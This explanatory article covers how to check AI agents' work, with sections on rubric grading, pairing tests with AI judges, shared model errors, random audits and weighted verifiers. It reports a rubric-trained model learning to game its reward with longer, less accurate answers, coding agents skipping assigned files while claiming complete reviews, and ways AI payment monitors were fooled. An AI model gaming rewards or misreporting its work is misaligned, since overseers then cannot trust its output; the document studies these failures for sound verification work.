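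*ResearchRubrics* (2025) compared ways of grading the items in a rubric for research reports. Allowing only "yes" or "no" instead of three grades raised agreement between AI judges and people by about 20 percentage points. Part of that gain is automatic, because two graders are more likely to match when they have fewer options.

A clearer rubric may also make judges agree more with one another without making them agree more with people. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had five AI judges score news summaries, medical conversations and chat responses. A model then rewrote the parts of each rubric on which the judges disagreed most. On the summaries, agreement among the judges rose from 0.58 to 0.65, but their agreement with human experts did not detectably change (0.50 before, 0.49 after). On the other two sets, neither kind of agreement clearly improved.

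Han and Kim suggest that a model rewriting an ambiguous item cannot know which meaning the human graders had in mind. It may choose a different one, which the judges then apply consistently. If the shop's rubric asks whether a report covers "the main competitors", five judges might all come to read this as the largest chains, when the owner is worried about the charity shop next door. Han and Kim recommend using the judges' disagreements to find unclear items and asking people what those items should mean.

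They also tried to check items with ordinary software, but none of their 75 items suited the four programs available. Those programs detected only simple features, such as repeated phrases and cut-off endings, so this result is weak evidence about what better software could check.

The content of the items seems to matter more than the choice of judge. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) had three Claude models grade reports on security weaknesses that the researchers had planted in simulated cloud systems. A report had to satisfy every item to pass. When a person wrote the items, 96% to 98% of the correct reports passed in most versions of the test, but only 2% to 8% passed when a model wrote them, mostly because the model's items required things that weren't part of the task, such as advice on fixing each weakness. The person knew what the weaknesses were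 when writing the items, so hand-written items would probably do less well in ordinary use.

Asking a model to improve a good rubric made it worse in two tests. In one, the share of correct reports that passed fell from 97% to 6% after the model's review. In the other, a model had learned from human verdicts on sample reports to add an item on whether the report covered every other real weakness. A later review deleted that item as "vague", and the share of omissions the rubric caught, among those its author had not anticipated, fell from 100% to between 8% and 25%. A team that has a model write its rubric should therefore test the rubric on several pieces of work that experts consider good, because tests with planted errors alone cannot reveal a rubric that rejects everything.

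### What agents leave out

An agent that works towards the items on a list may neglect whatever the list omits. The strongest evidence comes from training. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to answer medical questions and rewarded it for satisfying rubrics. Three leading AI models then compared its answers with those it had given before training. They preferred the new answers on 85.8% of questions when they judged with the rubric, but preferred the earlier answers on 78.4% when they judged without it.

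On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored about one point higher for completeness but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.9 lower for conciseness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, and less than 9% depended on whether they were correct or left something out. The model had learned to write longer answers, which contained more false claims. No people took part in the comparison, and the researchers did not test whether a different balance of rubric items would have prevented the drop in scores.

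An agent that only reads a rubric before starting may behave differently from a model trained on thousands of them. Schmalbach's agents did the programming correctly with or without a contract, but none described the remaining risks unless the instructions required it, in which case all of them did. The engineer at Anthropic saw a less obvious effect when a line in the criteria saying that the best designs are "museum quality" made the agent's web pages look more alike.

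The scoring method can make neglect worse. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that in a weighted sum, easy items can make up for a missed critical one. Suppose the shop gives one point for each of nine easy items, such as a summary and a list of sources, and three points for a sound sales forecast. A report with all nine easy items and a worthless forecast would still score 9 out of 12, or 75%.

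Requiring every item to pass would prevent this, but then a single badly written item can cause good work to be rejected. When Asgari and colleagues allowed one failed item, the share of correct reports that passed a model-written rubric rose from 5.6% to 69.4%. Sun and colleagues partly avoid both problems by separating "must" items from "should" items. Violating a "must" item fails the work, while violating a "should" item counts against it but isn't enough to fail it. The shop could make the forecast a "must" and the summary a "should".

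None of this helps with a requirement that nobody listed. Mahmoud and colleagues observe that listing what an answer should contain is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead.

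## How to combine direct checks with AI judgement

Tests check only what someone specified, and AI judges accept some errors that a test would catch, so many teams use both. The value of adding a second check depends mainly on how often it catches errors that the first one missed.

### The arithmetic of two verdicts

In the earlier example of 800 correct and 200 wrong results, the test accepts 784 correct results and 40 wrong ones, so about 95% of the results it accepts are correct. The shop then adds an AI judge that accepts 90% of correct results and 25% of wrong ones, and it uses a result only if both the test and the judge accept it. All these rates are illustrative.

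If the test and the judge make errors independently, the judge accepts about 706 of the 784 correct results and 10 of the 40 wrong ones, so about 98.6% of the results that both accept are correct.

But the 40 wrong results that passed the test may be unusually hard to spot. If the judge accepts 80% of them, 32 pass both checks, and the figure is only about 95.7%. The judge could still accept 50 of the 200 wrong results overall (25%), the same as before, with the other 18 among the 160 that the test rejects.

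Write *g* for the share of wrong results that the judge accepts among those the test has already accepted. With *r*₁ and *f*₁ for the test's error rates, and *r*₂ for the share of correct results that the judge rejects after they pass the test,

P(correct | both accept) = p(1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) / (p(1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) + (1 − p)f₁g)

| Rule for accepting a result | Correct results accepted | Wrong results accepted | Share correct |
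|---|---|---|---|
| Test alone | 784 | 40 | 95.1% |
| Judge alone | 720 | 50 | 93.5% |
| Both, with independent errors (*g* = 25%) | about 706 | 10 | 98.6% |
| Both, with shared errors (*g* = 80%) | about 706 | 32 | 95.7% |

After the test there are 19.6 correct results for every wrong one. The judge multiplies that ratio by (1 − r₂)/g, which is 3.6 when *g* is 25% and about 1.1 when *g* is 80%. At 90% the judge doesn't improve the ratio, because it accepts wrong and correct results at the same rate. The judge also rejects about 78 correct functions whatever *g* is, and with shared errors it stops only eight wrong ones.

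In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang and colleagues draw the same conclusion about any pair of checks. The important number is the share of the first check's misses that the second check also misses, and a team should measure it instead of assuming it. A programmer at the shop can do this by writing 50 functions that contain the kinds of fault agents make but still pass the shop's tests, then counting how many the judge accepts.

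### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Engineers faced this problem long before AI agents. In *N-version programming*, separate teams write the same program from one specification, and the system uses the output that most of the programs agree on. If there are three programs and they fail independently, two will rarely be wrong at once.

Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program for a simulated anti-missile system, without discussing it with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the outputs with those of a trusted reference program.

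Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, including two on which eight failed. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that independent failures would have produced about 127 tests on which at least two programs failed.

Knight and Leveson traced some of the shared failures to mistakes that people easily make. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. At least two missed one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. The shared faults they had analysed all involved programs from both universities, so a common teacher doesn't explain them. Some parts of a problem may be harder than others for everyone.

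Some supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of misdescribing it. Knight and Leveson had concluded only that voting might deliver less reliability than the theory predicts, and they did not claim that it never works. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, add that no experiment can establish independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical software needs.

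*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI, using the original specification and 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language. Forty-eight of the programs passed the first 200 tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the next million tests, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent.

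The specification in effect requires the smallest circle that contains three points. The most common mistake, made by many agents, was to calculate the circle that passes through all three. That circle can be far too large when the points form a long, flat triangle. The mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in programs by several companies' agents, so changing the language or the supplier did not remove it.

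Voting still reduced failures. On average, a single program failed 387 times and a group of three failed 131 times. Much of the gain came from outvoting one very poor program, which caused more than half of all failures. The other 47 programs averaged about 173 failures each. Majority voting can't correct a mistake that two of the three programs share, and the worst groups still failed 419 times.

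### Models that share mistakes

AI judges are similar programs trained on overlapping data. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when different companies had built them. The researchers also used some of the models as judges. These judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same one.

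Statisticians can express this overlap as a number of equivalent independent judges. If *n* judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, the number is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Nine judges count as nine independent judges when ρ is zero, but as one when ρ is one. Adding judges never raises this effective number above 1/ρ.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two responses. *SynthAVE* (2026) describes a panel that checked product data for online shops.

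| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues, small open models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, leading models from three companies | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

The three leading models were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Choosing judges from different companies helped in *SynthAVE*, where the error correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Mixing companies made almost no difference among the leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested.

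When all nine judges in Kohli's study agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been unanimously wrong. However, the study took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, and people disagreed about many of the sentences, so some of the judges' shared errors may have been reasonable readings. Shared errors are harder to dismiss on legal questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%.

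The number of equivalent judges does not predict how accurate a vote will be. When Hossain and colleagues added five weak judges to six leading ones, the equivalent number doubled from 1.9 to 3.8, but the majority's accuracy rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%. The three leading models from different companies reached 93.3% without the others. Judges that make different errors are worth adding only if they are also reasonably accurate.

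### Counting sources instead of votes

A team can often gain more from new evidence than from another model. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Luca Zanolini of AI monitors that approve payments. Every reliable way of fooling the monitors worked through a source of evidence they shared. A rule that counted independent sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best rule that counted votes blocked 7.4% at the same level of safety.

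The likely reason is that extra votes add little information when they rest on the same evidence. If three monitors read the same forged invoice, all three may approve it. A rule that counts votes then has to require so many approvals that it also holds up honest payments. In the shop, the order database, the payment provider's receipt and the approval system's own log count as three sources, while three judges that all read the agent's summary of a refund count as one.

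Separate checks can still be wrong at the same time. Lean's kernel and nanoda both accepted the same false proof because of unrelated bugs. The verdicts also have to be about the same version of the work. If the agent edits the refund function after it passes the tests, and the judge reads the edited version, the two verdicts are about different code and don't support each other. The shop can prevent this by recording a hash of the code with each verdict and installing the code only if its hash matches both.

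### A test first, then a judge

The simplest arrangement is to run a direct check first and have the AI judge review only the work that passes. The shop runs its tests on every function, returns those that fail to the agent and sends those that pass to the judge. If both must accept a function, the order affects only the total cost, not which functions are accepted. At $0.10 for a test run and $1 for a verdict, testing first costs $924 for the 1,000 results, and judging first costs $1,077.

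The judge can then focus on what the tests don't cover. For the refund function, it might look for other places in the software that issue refunds, or for a fault that appears when a customer clicks twice. It should get a list of what the tests covered, but not a statement that the work is correct, because that could sway its verdict.

Ordinary software can also check the judge. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which coding agents skipped files they were supposed to review in 68% of runs. In four fifths of those runs, the agents claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap. A log of which files the judge opened would take almost no effort to keep and would reveal skipped files, though it can't show whether the judge understood the files it opened.

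### A judge that decides where to look harder

An AI judge can flag doubtful results for a more time-consuming check instead of rejecting them itself. That check might be an hour of review by a programmer or a recalculation from the original records.

In the example with independent errors, the judge would flag 108 of the 824 functions that passed the test, including 30 of the 40 wrong ones. A programmer who makes no mistakes would fix those 30 and clear the other 78. The shop would keep all 784 correct functions and 10 wrong ones. If the programmer instead checked 108 functions chosen at random, they would find about five wrong ones. With *g* at 80%, the judge would flag 86 functions, eight of them wrong, and the programmer would find about four wrong ones by checking 86 at random.

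When there is time to run the slow check, using the judge this way is better than letting it reject work, because a false alarm then wastes time but doesn't discard a good function. The programmer should also review a random sample of unflagged functions to find out what the judge misses.

If an AI judge is to decide when a person reviews the work, its signal has to separate doubtful work from sound work. *Trust-or-Escalate* uses a single model's confidence as that signal. Kohli warns that disagreement within a panel is a weaker signal, because judges that share an error will agree on it. Systems that look equally good can need very different amounts of human review. Wang and colleagues mention two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

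People also need to know what to look for. In another study that Wang and colleagues cite, 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident while missing silent faults, because their general checks couldn't reveal them. A flag is therefore more useful when it comes with a case to try, such as a coat the customer bought on sale.

### A judge that writes or audits the tests

A model's judgement lasts longer when it is turned into a test, because anyone can rerun the test after the next change. *Agentic Verification* (Osmani, 2026) recommends that agents write tests of whole user journeys, comparisons between old and new software, and properties that must hold for every input. One such property is that doing something twice should have the same effect as doing it once. Testing for it would catch the refund function that pays twice when a customer clicks the button twice.

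Osmani also warns that the agent and the test may share a misunderstanding. The shop can reduce that risk in four steps:

1. A model that has not seen the agent's code writes tests from the refund rule.
2. The shop runs the tests on a version that it knows to be right. Any test that fails demands something the rule does not.
3. The shop runs them on versions with planted faults. If a fault survives, the tests have a gap.
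4. Someone who knows the business compares a few expected amounts with figures from outside the software, such as the accountants' spreadsheet.

The last step matters because a fresh model may repeat the agent's misreading, as the agents' circles show.

Comparing several attempts at the same program is useful even without a majority vote. If their outputs differ, someone should check the specification. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, the specification was unclear about which of two equivalent angles to compare, and the choice changed the answer in close cases. Developers can use a disagreement like that to work out which question to ask before the software goes live.

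### Different evidence for each requirement

In the arrangements described so far, the two verdicts mostly cover the same question, but often they cover different ones. For example, a test may confirm the refund amounts while a judge assesses the message to the customer. If a team adds the verdicts into one score, the score will hide the fact that the test didn't check the message.

Richard and colleagues describe how engineers organise this kind of evidence in an *assurance case*, which consists of claims about what must hold, the evidence for each claim, and an argument for why that evidence supports it. For the refund, one claim is that the amount is right for every kind of discount. The evidence might be a thousand generated orders, and the argument must include reasons to believe those orders resemble real ones. Richard and colleagues consider the argument the weakest part for agents,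 since an agent may behave differently in use than in a test. FormalJudge and Lean4Agent automate part of this structure by sending each condition to the method that can determine whether it holds.

Small doubts about separate requirements add up. If a result has five requirements and the evidence leaves a 3% chance of an error in each, the chance of at least one error is at most 15%, whether or not the errors are independent. If 15% is too high, the team should next check the requirement with the largest remaining doubt.

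### Random audits by experts

For judged tasks, no test can show which accepted results are wrong, but an expert can estimate how many are by checking a random sample. Suppose an agent answers complaints for the shop, and an AI judge reads each reply before it goes out. A supervisor picks 300 accepted replies at random, reads each one carefully and finds no errors.

If the true error rate were *e*, a sample of *n* replies would contain no errors with probability

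(1 − e)ⁿ

With *n* at 300, this probability falls to 5% when *e* is about 1%. The shop can therefore say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of accepted replies are wrong. As a rule of thumb, if a sample of *n* replies has no errors, the shop can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 3/*n*. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the supervisor would need about 3,000 replies with no errors. Showing that it is below one in a billion would take about three billion, which is why audits can't certify life-critical systems.

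Reading 300 replies at four minutes each takes 20 hours. The sample has to be random, because reading only the replies that customers complained about reveals little about ordinary ones. If the supervisor notices only 80% of errors, finding none in the sample supports an upper limit of about 1.2% on the error rate. The result applies only to the agent, judge and kind of complaint that produced the sample, so the shop has to repeat the check when it changes the model or starts selling a new kind of product.

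### Correcting a judge's average

An audit ignores the verdicts on all the replies that the supervisor did not read. *Prediction-powered inference* uses them. A judge assesses a large number of results, experts assess a small random sample, and the difference between them on that sample corrects the judge's average. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the estimate as

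θ = p̂ − (1/m) Σ (Ŷⱼ − Yⱼ)

Here p̂ is the share of results in the large set that the judge accepts, *m* is the number of results in the experts' sample, and Ŷⱼ and Yⱼ are the judge's and the expert's verdicts on result *j*, with 1 for correct and 0 for wrong.

For example, the judge accepts 88% of 5,000 replies. Supervisors read 200 others, chosen at random. The judge accepts 180 of those and the supervisors accept 160, so the judge's acceptance rate is 10 percentage points too high. The corrected estimate is that 78% of the replies are good.

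If the judge and the supervisors disagree on 24 of the 200, the margin of error is about plus or minus 4.7 points. The supervisors' verdicts alone would give a margin of 5.5 points, so adding the judge narrows it about as much as 80 more expert reviews would. With a poor judge that disagrees with the supervisors on 40 of the 200, the plain formula would give a wider margin than the supervisors' verdicts alone.

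The correction works even when the judge's bias is large, as long as the experts' sample is random. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) explains that each further judged example then makes the estimate more precise without adding new bias. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes a test on R-Judge, a benchmark of agents' records with safety labels. The AI judge was off by about 13 points, but the corrected estimates were still reliable, and their margins of error were 16% to 20% narrower than with human labels alone. Estimates from the judge alone had even narrower margins but missed the true value too often.

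That saving is useful but small, and there may be a limit to how large it can get. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that when a judge is no more capable than the model it assesses, no correction can reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than half. The method also estimates only an average, so a shop that learns that 22% of its replies are poor still doesn't know which ones.

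### Weighting many weak judges

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) describes Weaver, a system that picks one answer from the many a model writes to each question. Weaver chooses using scores that a group of imperfect verifiers gives to every answer. The verifiers are AI judges and *reward models*, which are models trained to score answers.

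A plain average gives every verifier the same influence, although the best ones in the study chose right answers far more often than the worst. Learning good weights normally takes many answers that people have already marked. Weaver needs only about 1% of the questions to have known answers, often five to ten. It works as follows:

1. It turns each verifier's scores into yes or no, and drops verifiers that carry little information.
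2. It uses the known answers to estimate π, the share of all answers that are right.
3. It counts how often each pair of verifiers says yes to the same answer.
4. It works out how accurate each verifier must be to produce those counts.
5. It combines the votes, with more weight for the accurate verifiers, and picks the answer most likely to be right.

The fourth step uses an equation for each pair of verifiers *i* and *j*:

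P(both say yes) = aᵢaⱼπ + bᵢbⱼ(1 − π)

Here *a* is the chance that a verifier accepts a right answer, and *b* is the chance that it accepts a wrong one. We get the left side by counting, and with enough pairs we can solve the equations for the unknown rates.

Weaver chose correctly among Llama 3.3 70B's answers to reasoning and mathematics questions 87.7% of the time on average, an improvement of 13.5% over a majority vote among the answers and 17.1% over a plain average of the verifiers' scores. Running dozens of verifiers on every answer takes a lot of computation, so the researchers trained one small model to imitate the combined score. This model kept 98.7% of Weaver's accuracy and cut the computation for checking by up to 99.97%.

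The equation assumes that verifiers make errors independently of each other, given the correct answer, but the measurements of shared errors contradict this. If two verifiers both accept replies that quote an outdated returns policy, Weaver may count their agreement as evidence of accuracy and give both more weight. Kohli found that established weighting methods closed at most 11% of the gap between a real panel and one whose members make errors independently.

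The two results are compatible. Kohli's nine judges were about equally accurate, so weighting them could improve little. Weaver's verifiers varied widely in accuracy, so ignoring the bad ones helps a lot. Weaver's questions also had definite answers, which the researchers could use to measure its success. For complaint replies or fund memos, a team would first have to collect expert verdicts. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a trusted set of this kind to look for errors the judges share, as well as to estimate each judge's accuracy.

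### A procedure for one task

Checking the investment firm's memo about a fund's first reports requires most of these methods. The firm can use four steps to decide whether to accept the memo.

**1. List the requirements.** Before anyone reads the memo, the firm writes down what would make it wrong. Then a second person or an AI tries to describe a memo that has none of the listed faults but would still mislead the client. For example, if a memo could pass by reporting every small pricing error and omitting the large one, the list needs an item about completeness.

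**2. The firm should get the strongest evidence worth paying for on each requirement.** A check is worth paying for if it costs less than the loss it prevents. If two checks cover the same requirement, they should draw on different sources.

| Requirement | Evidence | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Every price is in the right currency | A program compares each price with the market's | The exchange's records |
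| The holdings add up to the reported total | A recalculation | The fund's files |
| The memo mentions every problem that could change the reports | An AI judge that opens the files, then a manager for anything it flags | The fund's files and the manager's own knowledge |
| The advice to release or hold the reports is right | An experienced manager's decision | Knowledge of the client |

**3. Measuring the errors that get past every check.** The firm puts 60 known errors into old memos, one in each, and sends them through every check, including the manager's review. If all 60 are caught, the firm can be 95% confident that its checks miss fewer than 5% of such errors. If one memo in ten has an error before checking, no more than about 0.5% of accepted memos would be wrong. Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones, so the firm should also audit random accepted memos as they accumulate.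 For a new kind of work, it should treat the rate of missed errors as unknown.

**4. Findings that are still unsettled should be held back if an error would do serious harm.** The firm can send a report with an awkward sentence in it, but it shouldn't state a holding's value as fact when that value could be either $260,000 or $26 million, even if the judge is fairly sure which figure is right. It can send the confirmed part of the report and mark the holding as unconfirmed, or delay the whole report. Richard and colleagues recommend giving every remaining doubt an owner and an expiry date. Here the owner might be the fund's manager, who has until Friday to confirm the price with the exchange. If the price is still unconfirmed by then, the firm doesn't send the report.
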